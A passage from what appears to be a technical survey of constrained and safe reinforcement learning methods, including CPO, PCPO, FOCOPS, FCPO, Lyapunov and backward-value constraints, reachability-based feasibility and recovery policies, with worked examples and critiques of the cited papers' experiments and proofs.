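When the previous policy is within the budget, CPO gets slightly more reward than PCPO. PCPO's reward step raises the two parameters by 0.085 and 0.113, and the projection then reduces the first increase to 0.05. This leaves room for a larger increase in the second parameter, but PCPO doesn't use it. *CSPO* describes the same trade-off, noting that PCPO is simpler because it separates reward from cost, but that it handles the constraint only after the reward step.

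PCPO has the advantage when the previous policy is far over budget. The projection always has a solution as long as the cost gradient is not zero, because it may leave the trust region. In the example, it ends at almost four times the permitted KL divergence, where the linear prediction of cost is less reliable. The theory reflects this. For a policy that starts within the budget, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. For one that starts e above it, δ in the bound becomes

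δ + e² / (2g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c).

With e = 5, this is 0.041 instead of 0.01, and the permitted excess rises from 140 to about 284. The projected policy meets the budget in the linear model but may exceed it when the agent runs the policy.

Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues report that, across four kinds of task, including two in traffic control, PCPO averaged over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the earlier methods. For the same reward, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO on a circle task and 15 times less on a gathering task, both with a point mass. All algorithms used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in Achiam and colleagues' experiments. In the two-parameter example, this would cut CPO's largest reduction in cost per update from 2.8 to 0.28, while the projection could still cover the whole distance in one update, so part of the difference may come from the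 choice of step size.

Projection by parameter distance satisfied the constraint more often, but projection by KL divergence improved reward more steadily. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues attribute the KL version's weaker constraint satisfaction to poor estimates of H, which can point the correction in a bad direction when the policy has many parameters.

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (CUP, 2022) belongs to the same family. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe CUP and PCPO as methods that improve the reward inside the trust region and then project the policy into the feasible set. They think these methods often produce policies that are too conservative for practical use.

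### Solving for action probabilities directly

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids both the matrix H and the linear model. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, begin by asking which policy would be best if it could be any assignment of probabilities to actions, and not just one that the neural network can represent. If π_k is within the budget, the answer to CPO's exact problem is

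π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp{(A(s, a) − νA_c(s, a))/λ} / Z(s),

where A is the reward advantage and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The network then learns to imitate π* in the states that π_k visited.

Suppose that π_k drives fast or slowly with equal probability, that driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and that driving slowly has a reward advantage of −1 and a cost advantage of −2. With λ = 1 and ν = 0, π* ignores cost and drives fast with a probability of 88%. At ν = 0.5, the weighted cost advantage cancels the reward advantage, and the probability stays at 50%. At ν = 1, it falls to 12%. A larger λ keeps π* closer to π_k. With λ = 2 and ν = 0, the probability of driving fast is 73%.

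Finding the exact λ and ν would require computing Z(s), a sum or integral over all actions, in every state. Zhang and colleagues instead keep λ fixed throughout training and adjust ν after each round using the Lagrangian method's rule for the multiplier, up to a chosen maximum. This makes FOCOPS simpler, but it no longer recalculates the multiplier from scratch in each update as CPO does, so ν can again lag behind the policy. In deriving the rule, Zhang and colleagues treat the candidate's expected cost advantage as zero, which is exact for π_k and approximately true for policies close to it.

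To stay near π_k, the algorithm also skips any state where the network's KL divergence from π_k already exceeds δ. The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's, but it applies to π* with the correct λ and ν. The agent runs the network, which only approximates π* and uses a fixed λ and an adjusted ν, so the intermediate policies are not guaranteed to be safe. Sun and colleagues saw the effect in two circle tasks with a budget of 25, where some FOCOPS episodes cost more than 100.

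### Giving every update a solution

Sun and colleagues address the case in which the trust region contains no policy within the budget. Their algorithm, Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), allows a candidate to exceed the budget but charges for it. With a single cost, each update maximises the surrogate return minus

σ max{0, Ĵ_c(π) − d},

subject to the trust region. Every candidate now satisfies the cost constraint in its relaxed form, and π_k is always inside the trust region, so the update always has a solution. The penalty is also exact: if the original update has a solution and σ is at least as large as the best multiplier, the two problems have the same solution. In the two-parameter example with a previous policy 1 below the budget, the best multiplier is about 0.07, and any larger σ reproduces CPO's step.

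The methods differ when the previous policy's cost is 5 above the budget. With σ = 1, the penalised update reduces the predicted cost by 2.75 and the predicted reward by 0.28. CPO's recovery step reduces cost by 2.83 and reward by 0.42. The penalised objective still includes the reward, so the algorithm can improve reward in directions that hardly affect cost. As σ grows, the penalised update approaches CPO's recovery step.

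Sun and colleagues prove that for a large enough σ, the degree of violation never increases, and once a policy is within the budget, all later policies are too. The theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that, like Achiam and colleagues' stricter update, adds the surrogate's possible error to both the reward and the cost, and therefore takes very small steps. The practical algorithm also uses π_k to estimate the cost, but it relies on a trust region instead and doesn't guarantee that policies stay within the budget. Its bound equals CPO's plus any excess that remains in the surrogate.

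FCPO solves each update by alternating between adjusting the policy, the permitted excess and a multiplier. The policy step uses PPO's clipped objective, which limits how much an update gains from changing an action's probability, and stops early if the KL divergence becomes too large. The theorem does not cover these approximations either.

FCPO kept its average cost within the budget of 25 on six of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, compared with four for CPO and three for FOCOPS. On the swimming task, its reward was 147 at a cost of 19.4, while CPO's was 39 at a cost of 26.7. On the two goal-reaching tasks, FCPO had the highest reward but exceeded the budget, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Changing σ from 5 to 40 had little effect.

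Sun and colleagues trained the policies in this comparison with one fixed random seed and varied the seed only in evaluation, so the reported spread does not show how much results vary between training runs. On one circle task, the entries for CPO and P3O, another penalty method, are identical down to the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. An average within the budget can also hide high-cost runs. On the circle task with a point agent, FCPO's cost averaged 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.2.

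### Penalising a policy before it reaches the budget

An exact penalty is zero until the surrogate cost reaches the budget. The best policy often lies right at that boundary, where a small error in the estimate can push the true cost over the budget. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a penalty before the surrogate cost reaches the budget. This method is also abbreviated PCPO, but it does not project policies.

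With z for the surrogate excess, Ĵ_c(π) − d, the penalty is

−log(−z)/τ if z ≤ −1/τ²,

τz + (1 + 2 log τ)/τ otherwise.

The logarithm makes the penalty steeper as the candidate's cost approaches the budget. With τ = 10, the penalty's slope is 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the budget, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 when it is 0.01 below, after which it stays at 10. This straight section lets the algorithm handle policies that are already over the budget, because a pure logarithm would become infinite at the budget and be undefined beyond it.

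It also means that the penalty does not stop a policy from exceeding the budget. The penalty is only 0.56 at the budget, and a candidate that gains more than 10 units of reward for each unit of cost would do better by exceeding it. The update that the algorithm actually performs limits KL divergence but not cost, so it does not enforce the constraints, although Ning Yang and colleagues write that the method adheres to them throughout the iterations. As in CPO, the estimate comes from π_k, so an error in the surrogate can also take the true cost over the budget.

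One of their theoretical claims is also too strong. They state that the method's total violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without limit, whatever the starting policy. In a task where no policy can exceed the budget, both totals are zero, so the claim can't hold in general unless violations can be negative.

The method also gives the agent a bonus near the boundary for actions that strongly affect the cost. Ning Yang and colleagues intend this to guide exploration towards behaviour that stays within the budget. However, the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises the cost sharply receives the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The method therefore has to rely on the penalty to avoid violations.

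Ning Yang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds. They set each budget at half the cost of an agent trained without constraints. The table gives average results for their method and three others.

| Task (budget) | Measure | Proactive method | CUP | FOCOPS | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | Return | 1,342 | 1,077 | 1,152 | 1,307 |
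| | Cost | 239 | 234 | 254 | 259 |
| Walker (333) | Return | 3,572 | 2,649 | 3,084 | 2,785 |
| | Cost | 313 | 293 | 386 | 295 |
| Ant (465) | Return | 3,752 | 3,569 | 3,388 | 3,444 |
| | Cost | 449 | 559 | 443 | 467 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | Return | 3,747 | 2,494 | 3,111 | 3,303 |
| | Cost | 432 | 369 | 518 | 515 |

On all four tasks, the proactive method stayed within the cost budget and had the highest return of the methods that did. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), an earlier method with a logarithmic barrier, earned more on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its costs of 505 and 476 were over the limit. CUP met three of the four budgets, usually with much lower returns, which fits the complaint that projection methods are conservative. Ning Yang and colleagues also report that their method's cost stayed below the limit throughout training on two other tasks, in which agents move in a circle.

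## Lyapunov and backward-value constraints for a cost budget

A cost budget limits the total cost of a whole run, but an agent chooses its actions one state at a time. CPO and its successors apply this limit directly by estimating a candidate policy's total cost, but the estimate is reliable only near the previous policy. Lyapunov methods use the previous policy to convert the budget into a separate condition on the actions in each state. If the calculations are exact, every candidate that meets all these conditions is within the budget, even if it differs greatly from the previous policy.

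### The problem with equal shares

The simplest conversion gives every step an equal share of the budget. With a budget of 10 and runs of 20 steps, each step may have an expected cost of at most 0.5, which keeps the expected total at or below 10. However, this limit also excludes a delivery robot that crosses a busy hall once per run at a cost of 4 and has no other costs, even though its total is less than half the budget.

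*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) instead starts from a reference policy that already meets the budget, such as the policy with the lowest expected cost. The reference policy's costs show where in a run costs arise, so the algorithm only has to divide up the unused part of the budget.

### Cost-to-go plus an allowance

Let V_c^k(x) be the expected cost that the previous policy π_k still has to incur from state x, without discounting, and let N^k(x) be the expected number of steps left in the run. Chow and colleagues add an allowance ε for each remaining step:

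L(x) = V_c^k(x) + εN^k(x).

At the starting state x₀, L must not exceed the budget d. The largest constant allowance is therefore

ε = (d − V_c^k(x₀)) / N^k(x₀).

For a budget of 10, a reference cost of 6 and an expected run length of 20 steps, ε is (10 − 6)/20 = 0.2, and L starts at 10. If 10 steps and a cost of 3 remain under the reference policy halfway through a run, L is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.

The candidate policy must satisfy, in every state,

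c(x) + E_π[L(x′)] ≤ L(x),

where E_π averages over the candidate's actions and their random outcomes. L is thus a limit on the expected cost still to come, and each step has to lower it by at least the cost of that step. Control theorists call such a function, which cannot increase as a system runs, a Lyapunov function. They often use one to represent energy.

### Why the condition is safe and always has a solution

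By definition, L(x) equals c(x) plus ε plus the expected value of L at the state that π_k reaches next. For the reference policy, it follows that

c(x) + E_{π_k}[L(x′)] = L(x) − ε.

A reference policy within the budget has an allowance of at least zero, so in every state it satisfies its own condition and the update has a solution.

For any candidate that satisfies the condition, applying it at x₀ and then at each later state gives

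L(x₀) ≥ c(x₀) + E_π[L(x₁)] ≥ c(x₀) + E_π[c(x₁) + L(x₂)] ≥ …

Each application replaces a value of L with the cost of one step plus the value of L at the next state. Since L is zero once the run has ended, the right side becomes the candidate's total expected cost, so J_c(π) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d.

When the budget is zero and the cost marks violations, a safe reference policy leaves no allowance. Inside that policy's feasible region, the condition then becomes the same limit on the next state as in feasible policy iteration.

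### Safe policy iteration

Subtracting the reference policy's equation from the candidate's condition gives

Σ_a (π(a|x) − π_k(a|x)) Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε,

where Q_L(x, a) is the expected value of L after action a. The candidate's choice of actions may therefore raise the expected L by at most ε compared with the reference policy's choice. This condition is linear in the action probabilities, so the algorithm only has to solve a small linear programme in each state. Chow and colleagues call the resulting algorithm safe policy iteration. Each round has three steps:

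1. Compute the cost-to-go, the allowance and L for the previous policy.
2. Compute the previous policy's expected return for each action, and choose the action probabilities with the highest expected return that satisfy the condition.
3. Make the new policy the reference for the next round.

Suppose the delivery robot passes one junction in every run, where a shortcut would raise the expected cost of the run from 6 to 10 without changing its length. The reference policy never takes the shortcut. A policy that always took it would use exactly the budget, but L is 4 higher along the shortcut, so with an allowance of 0.2 the robot can take it with a probability of at most 0.2/4, or 5%. The robot cannot use the allowances of the other 19 steps at the junction.

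Replacing the reference policy recovers most of this loss. After the first update, the expected cost is 6.2 and the new allowance is 0.19, so the probability can rise by another 4.75 percentage points. Each update closes a twentieth of the remaining gap, and the probability passes 90% after 45 updates. If the reference policy never changed, the probability would stay at 5%.

### Dividing the allowance between states

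The allowance can differ between states. If the algorithm assigned all 4 units to the junction, the robot could take the shortcut every time after a single update. But the algorithm starts without information about which states matter.

Chow and colleagues' general formula maximises the sum of the allowances over all states. Its solution gives the whole allowance to the state that the reference policy is expected to visit least, because each unit of allowance there uses the least budget. If that state had 0.01 expected visits per run, it would receive an allowance of 400 and every other state would receive none. If the reference policy never visits some state, the sum has no maximum. Chow and colleagues use the constant allowance in their learning algorithms instead.

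They want the allowance to be large because they expect it to permit more policies. The later paper *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), which builds on the same function, gives the same reason. The argument works if all actions lead to runs of the same length, but it can fail otherwise. For example, an action might add ten steps to a run but no cost. Without an allowance, this action does not raise L, so the candidate may use it freely. An allowance of 0.2 makes the action raise L by 2, and the candidate may then increase its probability by only 10 percentage points.

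### Steady improvement towards a policy that may not be the best

For finite, known models, Chow and colleagues prove that if the starting policy is within the budget, every later policy is too, and that the expected return never falls in any state. The proof of improvement resembles the one for feasible policy iteration, but it covers every state because the previous policy satisfies the condition everywhere.

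The policies also converge if the algorithm adds terms that give each optimisation problem a unique solution. But the limit need not be the best policy within the budget. Suppose every run passes two junctions, A and B, each with a shortcut that adds 4 to the cost. The shortcut at A adds 1 to the return, and the one at B adds 2. The best policy within the budget always takes the shortcut at B and never the one at A, so it gains 2 in return.

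Safe policy iteration with a constant allowance treats the junctions separately. Both shortcuts increase the return, so every update raises both probabilities equally. They approach 50%, where the budget is used up and the gain in return is only 1.5. No update moves cost from A to B, because the robot would have to give up the shortcut at A, which would lower the return there. The Lagrangian method applies the same multiplier to cost everywhere. With any multiplier between 0.25 and 0.5, only the shortcut at B is worth taking.

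Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy if the reference policy is close enough to one. Let T be the longest possible run, c_max the highest cost of a step, and D the distance between the two policies in a state, measured as in CPO's bound. One requirement is that in every state

D ≤ (d − V_c^k(x₀)) / (2T²c_max).

With T = 20 and c_max = 1, the example allows a difference of 4/800, or half a percentage point. Another requirement can be even stricter. If some policy could incur the highest cost at all T steps, D must be zero, and the reference policy must already be optimal. The theorem also uses a different allowance, which is unknown during training because it depends on the distance to the optimal policy.

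Chow and colleagues justify replacing the reference policy by saying that it will eventually be close enough to the optimal policy for the theorem to apply. With a single junction, it is not close enough until it is optimal. If p is the probability of the shortcut, the distance to the optimal policy is 1 − p and the unused budget is 4(1 − p). The theorem then requires 1 − p ≤ 0.005(1 − p), which holds only when p = 1. The robot still approaches the optimal policy, so the requirement is sufficient but not necessary. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms have no guarantee of optimality.

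### What neural networks change

For large problems, Chow and colleagues train one network to estimate the remaining cost and another to estimate the number of remaining steps. The two estimates together give L and the constant allowance. The algorithm solves the linear programme in a sample of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions, a step called policy distillation. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) also uses linear programming and distillation to compute its policy.

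The proof of safety then no longer applies exactly, because it requires the true L and a policy that meets the condition in every state. Small errors can add up over a run. If the condition fails by 0.1 at each of 20 steps, the total cost can exceed the budget by 2. A random starting policy may also have a cost above the budget, in which case the allowance is negative and the policy violates its own condition.

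*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles. With discounting, the allowance becomes (1 − γ)(d − J_c(π_k)), which is 0.04 for an unused budget of 4 and γ = 0.99. The paper offers two ways to enforce the condition.

The first algorithm changes the parameters of the policy network. It cannot check the conditions in every state, so it averages them over sampled states. Chow and colleagues show that this averaged condition is equivalent to CPO's linearised cost constraint. It is weaker than the separate conditions, because decreases in L in some states can offset a large increase in another.

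The second corrects each action before the agent takes it. Let g be the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, evaluated at the reference policy's action. The algorithm replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the linearised condition. If the reference action is 0, the proposed action is 0.1 and g is 2, the proposal would raise L by about 0.2. If the allowance is 0.04, the algorithm reduces the action to 0.02.

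### Experiments with the Lyapunov method

Chow and colleagues first tested their method on a 25 × 25 grid with a known model. The agent had to reach a goal in as few moves as possible and incurred a cost of 1 each time it was on an obstacle. In the standard setting, the budget was 5, obstacles covered 30% of the grid, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. The researchers varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials.

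Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and earned good returns at every obstacle density. Two conservative substitutes for the constraint, one of which divided the budget into equal shares, were also safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became more common. On a 60 × 60 grid, safe policy iteration took about 25 minutes, with about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each. An exact linear programme for the whole task found the optimal policy but took over two and a half hours.

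Chow and colleagues then trained neural networks without a model of the environment, using budgets of 1 and 5. The agent saw either its position or an image of the grid. These runs began with random policies, and the algorithm replaced the reference policy every 50 iterations. Once it had found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe, and in some cases the returns were similar to those of unconstrained training. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and violated the budget more, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. The returns and costs are presented as curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences.

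Chow and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on four simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds. The Lyapunov methods soon brought the cost below its limit, while the cost of the Lagrangian method fluctuated around it. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than correcting parameters. For the comparison with CPO, they used their own PPO-based version of it without a line search, so the results do not show how the original algorithm would have performed.

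On a robot navigation task, every method converged to a collision energy above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the networks, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit. A policy trained with action correction later drove a real robot for 500 metres through an office, avoiding people and fixed obstacles.

### Counting the cost before a state

The Lyapunov condition looks only at costs still to come. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also estimate what the agent has already spent. Their backward value B^k(x) is the expected cost that π_k has incurred by the time it reaches x, including the cost of x itself. It follows the recursive equation

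B^k(x_t) = c(x_t) + E[B^k(x_{t−1})],

where E averages over the states from which π_k arrives at x_t. An algorithm can learn this function from ordinary runs, much as it learns the expected future cost. If three quarters of the visits to a state follow a cost of 1 and the rest follow a cost of 5, and the state itself costs nothing, its backward value is 2. A run that has already spent 5 is then subject to the same condition as one that has spent 1.

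In every state, the candidate must satisfy

B^k(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) Q_c^k(x, a) − c(x) ≤ d,

where Q_c^k(x, a) is the expected cost from x if the agent takes action a and then follows π_k. Both of the first two terms include the cost of x, so the formula subtracts it once.

This condition makes the entire unused budget available in each state, without an allowance. Suppose the reference policy has accumulated an average cost of 3 when the robot reaches the junction and has an expected cost of 3 from there on. The shortcut raises the expected remaining cost to 7 and the total to 10, which is within the budget, so the candidate policy may always take it.

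The condition is not safe on its own, however. If there are two such junctions, it permits both shortcuts, because at each junction it assumes that the robot follows the reference policy at the other. The candidate then has a cost of 14. Satija and colleagues therefore limit each update to

D ≤ (d − V_c^k(x₀)) / (2T²c_max)

in every state, where D now measures the distance between successive policies. The table compares the rules for the first update, with T = 20 and c_max = 1. It assumes that the reference policy takes the shortcuts so rarely that they do not affect the rounded figures.

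| Rule | Highest probability of each shortcut | Cost with one junction | Cost with two junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov condition, constant allowance | 5% | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Backward-value condition alone | 100% | 10 | 14 |
| Backward-value condition with limited updates | 0.5% | 6.02 | 6.04 |

With one junction, the limited updates need 460 rounds to raise the probability of the shortcut above 90%, about ten times as many as the Lyapunov method needs.

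### What the backward-value guarantee depends on

Satija and colleagues prove that if a policy is within the budget, these limited updates keep the next policy within it too. The proof uses only the distance between the two policies. Any policy this close to π_k exceeds π_k's cost by at most the unused budget, whether or not it satisfies the backward-value condition.

They see an advantage in assuming that successive policies are close, whereas the Lyapunov theory assumes that the reference policy is close to the optimal one. But the Lyapunov method uses that assumption only to show that the permitted set contains an optimal policy. Its proofs of safety and improvement do not need it.

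Satija and colleagues also claim that the return never falls in any state. Their proof assumes that π_k satisfies its own backward-value condition in every state, which does not follow from meeting the budget at the start. For example, a policy may have an average cost of 6 while 5% of its runs slip into a corridor and have a total cost of 15. The policy violates the condition in the corridor, and there may be no action there that satisfies it. The Lyapunov condition avoids this problem because a reference policy within the budget satisfies it in every state.

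The backward value also requires an ergodic model, in which an agent following any policy can eventually get from any state to any other and does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. Tasks that end and restart do not fit this description directly. Satija and colleagues acknowledge a gap between this assumption and their experiments, which also discount costs although the theory does not. They note that their condition is generally stricter than the original budget, so the final policy may be suboptimal by an unknown amount.

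### Experiments with backward values

Satija and colleagues compared their method with the Lyapunov method and unconstrained training on four tasks.

| Task | Cost | Budget | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 grid | 10 for each pit entered | 20 | Up to 200 |
| Point-Gather | 1 for each bomb collected | 4 | 15 |
| Safe-Cheetah | 1 for each step above the speed limit | 50 | Up to 200 |
| Point-Circle | 1 for each step outside a safe strip | 10 | 65 |

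The grid experiments used 20 random seeds and 200,000 training episodes. The backward-value method kept to the budget better than the Lyapunov method but had a somewhat lower return. The robot experiments used ten seeds and combined each method with two training algorithms, PPO and A2C, which both learn a policy and a value function together. The backward-value method stayed within the budget for most of training and did so more reliably than the Lyapunov method, especially with A2C.

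The exception was Point-Circle with PPO, where some runs ended with a good policy within the budget and others got stuck in states from which the agent could not recover. All runs started from random policies, so neither method had the safe starting policy that its theory requires. On the grid and Point-Circle, the backward-value method exceeded the budget early in training. Satija and colleagues tried each algorithm with and without a recovery rule, and with and without a 20% reduction in the budget, and reported the best version. The results are therefore for tuned methods, and a designer may get worse results on the first attempt.

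They also tested a version that computes the constraint from an older copy of the policy and updates that copy separately. On Point-Gather and Safe-Cheetah with PPO, this version kept to the budget about as well as the main one, though returns differed somewhat. It was easier to implement and faster to run, but the designer had to choose how often to update the copy and how strongly to pull the new policy's actions towards it.

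## Reference policies supplied from outside training

Most of the reference policies so far came from earlier in the same training run. A designer can also supply one from outside, such as an emergency controller or a record of how people drive. The outside policy may be poor, and how much harm this does depends on how the algorithm uses it.

### The safest policy as the reference

If the reference is the safest possible policy, the constraint on the next state covers the maximum feasible region X* from the first update, as with full braking for the car. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, derives this policy from the optimal feasibility function F*. In every state, the policy takes the action whose next state has the safest value of F*.

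Where F* is unknown, an algorithm can learn it from sampled transitions, but the undiscounted reachability equation gives the learner too little to go on. Take a car parked 5 metres from the obstacle. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation reads

F = max{−5, F}.

The correct value is −5, but every larger number also solves the equation. A network that starts with an estimate of 3 would never correct it, and the parked car would count as doomed.

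Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solve this problem with a discount factor. For the parked car, the discounted equation is

F = (1 − γ)(−5) + γ max{−5, F},

and −5 is its only solution. With γ = 0.9, repeated application turns 3 into 2.2, then 1.48, and the estimate is negative after five applications. With γ = 0.99, this takes 47. A higher γ therefore slows learning, but a lower one distorts the result more, as with the car that never brakes and still received a negative value at γ = 0.9. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that a run continues. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted versions gain convergence by changing what the function means.

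Fisac and colleagues compared their learned values with analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

A half-learned F* can be more dangerous than a poor reference policy. The poor policy's region is small, but it is safe if the algorithm has computed it correctly. An unfinished estimate of F* may not be the region of any policy, so there may be no way to stay inside it. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a good estimate takes many samples, which makes safety hard to guarantee while the agent is still learning online. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the learned policy as an untrusted oracle and places a supervisory controller over it.

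### Learning the region from recorded data

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, learn F* from a fixed set of recorded runs, some safe and some not, without letting the agent act. Their algorithm, FISOR, estimates the largest feasible region that the data supports, separately from learning the policy. In reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, the safety function and the policy change together, which Zheng and colleagues say makes training unstable.

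The optimal equation takes the lowest value over all possible actions, including actions that nobody recorded. The network can only guess their values, and the minimum picks out the guesses that are too optimistic. FISOR instead looks for a low value among the recorded actions. Let Q(x, u) be the reachability value of taking action u in state x and acting as safely as possible afterwards. FISOR chooses F(x) to minimise the average of

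w (Q(x, u) − F(x))²,

where w is 0.9 if Q(x, u) is below F(x) and 0.1 if it is above. Suppose that half the recorded actions in a state have a value of −2 and the other half a value of 4. An ordinary average gives 1, which would classify the state as unsafe. The weighted version gives −1.4, which is close to the value of the safer action.

The policy then reweights the recorded behaviour. In a feasible state, FISOR removes every action with Q(x, u) > 0 and multiplies the probability of each remaining action by exp(αA), where A is its reward advantage and α sets how strongly reward counts. Suppose the recorded drivers coast 50% of the time, brake gently 30% and brake hard 20%. If coasting is unsafe, α is 1, and the reward advantages are 0.5 for gentle braking and −1 for hard braking, the new policy brakes gently 87% of the time and hard 13%. In an infeasible state, FISOR ignores the reward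 and gives more weight to actions that lower the predicted violation.

The recorded data therefore supplies the reference. If no recorded driver ever braked harder than 5 m/s², the data gives FISOR no evidence that a car travelling at 10 m/s, 7 metres from the obstacle, can stop in time. More training on the same data would not help, because the agent never tries new actions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can hurt performance and suggest extending the method to online learning.

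The experiments compared FISOR with six other methods on 26 simulated tasks, using three seeds and strict cost limits of 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. FISOR was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task. Without its safety rule for infeasible states, the normalised cost on the first car-and-button task rose from 0.26 to 4.61, where 1 is the limit.

FISOR aims for zero violations, but these results show only that it met a small budget. On one pushing task, its normalised cost was 0.89. Its caution also lowered the reward on some tasks. In CarRun, where a car must stay below a speed limit, another offline method had zero cost and a reward of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for FISOR. On the swimming task, FISOR had zero cost, but its reward was slightly below zero.

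### Recovery policies and what their critics evaluate

A designer can train separate policies for the task and for emergencies instead of building safety into a single policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a task policy trained only to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained to avoid violations. A safety critic, Q_risk(x, u), estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after taking action u in state x. At each step, if the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead.

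For deterministic systems, this critic is the constraint decay function. Its value depends on which policy chooses the actions after u. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the composite policy (the task policy plus the policy that replaces it in emergencies) because the agent runs this policy.

The braking car example shows why the choice matters. The car is 12 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, the threshold is zero, and the critic is accurate. The table compares two pairs of policies in continuous time.

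| Policy that the critic evaluates | Task policy coasts, recovery policy brakes fully | Task policy brakes fully, recovery policy brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Recovery takes over at once, and the car stops 7 m short | Task policy keeps control, and the car stops 7 m short |
| Recovery policy | Car coasts for 7 m before recovery takes over | Recovery takes over at once, and the car crashes |
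| Composite policy | Car coasts for 7 m before recovery takes over | Task policy keeps control, and the car stops 7 m short |

A critic that evaluates the task policy does not account for the recovery policy's ability to intervene. It blocks coasting even when the car has plenty of room to stop, because its estimates treat the car as coasting forever. A critic that evaluates the recovery policy gives the same constraint as a fixed reference policy, so it works well when the recovery policy is good. When the recovery policy is weak, this critic rates almost every action as dangerous, so control passes to the recovery policy even though it cannot stop the car.

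The composite critic handles both cases, but it is harder to learn because the composite policy changes whenever the critic does. False alarms can also persist because the agent never executes blocked actions, so the critic has to evaluate them from earlier data or from similar actions that the agent did execute.

In practice, the threshold is positive and the critic discounts later violations. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, an action certain to cause an accident 16 steps later has a value of 0.185, so the agent may take it. Whether the recovery policy can still prevent the accident depends on how much warning it needs.

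The task policy also has to learn from steps on which the recovery policy acted instead. For example, when the task policy proposes driving on but the recovery policy brakes, the algorithm records the stop as the result of driving on. The task policy therefore learns that this proposal leads to a stop. In the ablation experiments, the agent rarely completed the task without this relabelling.

Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained the critic and the recovery policy on examples of violations, which people can collect under supervision. On a task where a robot arm must lift a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, although the main experiment used 20,000. Skipping pretraining hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterward.

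Recovery RL tests its method on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, and on a surgical research robot with three seeds. It scores each method by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to both. Its own method scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and three times as high on the robot. This ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one.

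The quality of the recovery policy mattered on the two block-lifting tasks, where a version that planned with a learned dynamics model did much better than one that learned its recovery actions directly. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so it had either taken over too late or chosen the wrong actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the signal that activates the recovery policy could also be used to call a human.

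### SPACE and baselines that may be unsafe

A recovery policy is useful only if it is safer than the task policy. Tsung-Yen Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, drop this requirement. Their algorithm, SPACE, uses a baseline policy to speed up learning, even if the baseline exceeds the cost budget or earns little reward. Each update has three steps:

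1. Improve the reward inside a trust region around the previous policy.
2. Move to the nearest policy whose distance from the baseline is within a limit m. The distance is the expected discounted sum of KL divergences over a run.
3. Move to the nearest policy that meets the cost budget d.

The baseline influences only the second step, and the algorithm applies the cost constraint last. As in projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), it estimates cost from the previous policy's data. The baseline therefore affects the direction of learning but does not define what counts as safe.

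If m stayed small around an unsafe baseline, no policy might satisfy both limits. SPACE therefore starts with a small m and widens it whenever the previous policy's cost was higher, or its reward lower, than in the round before. The new limit is

m + κ(J_c(π_k) − d)²,

where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.01, a budget of 10 and a cost of 14, m grows by 0.16. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region around the baseline overlap with the set of policies within the budget and reach the edge of that set.

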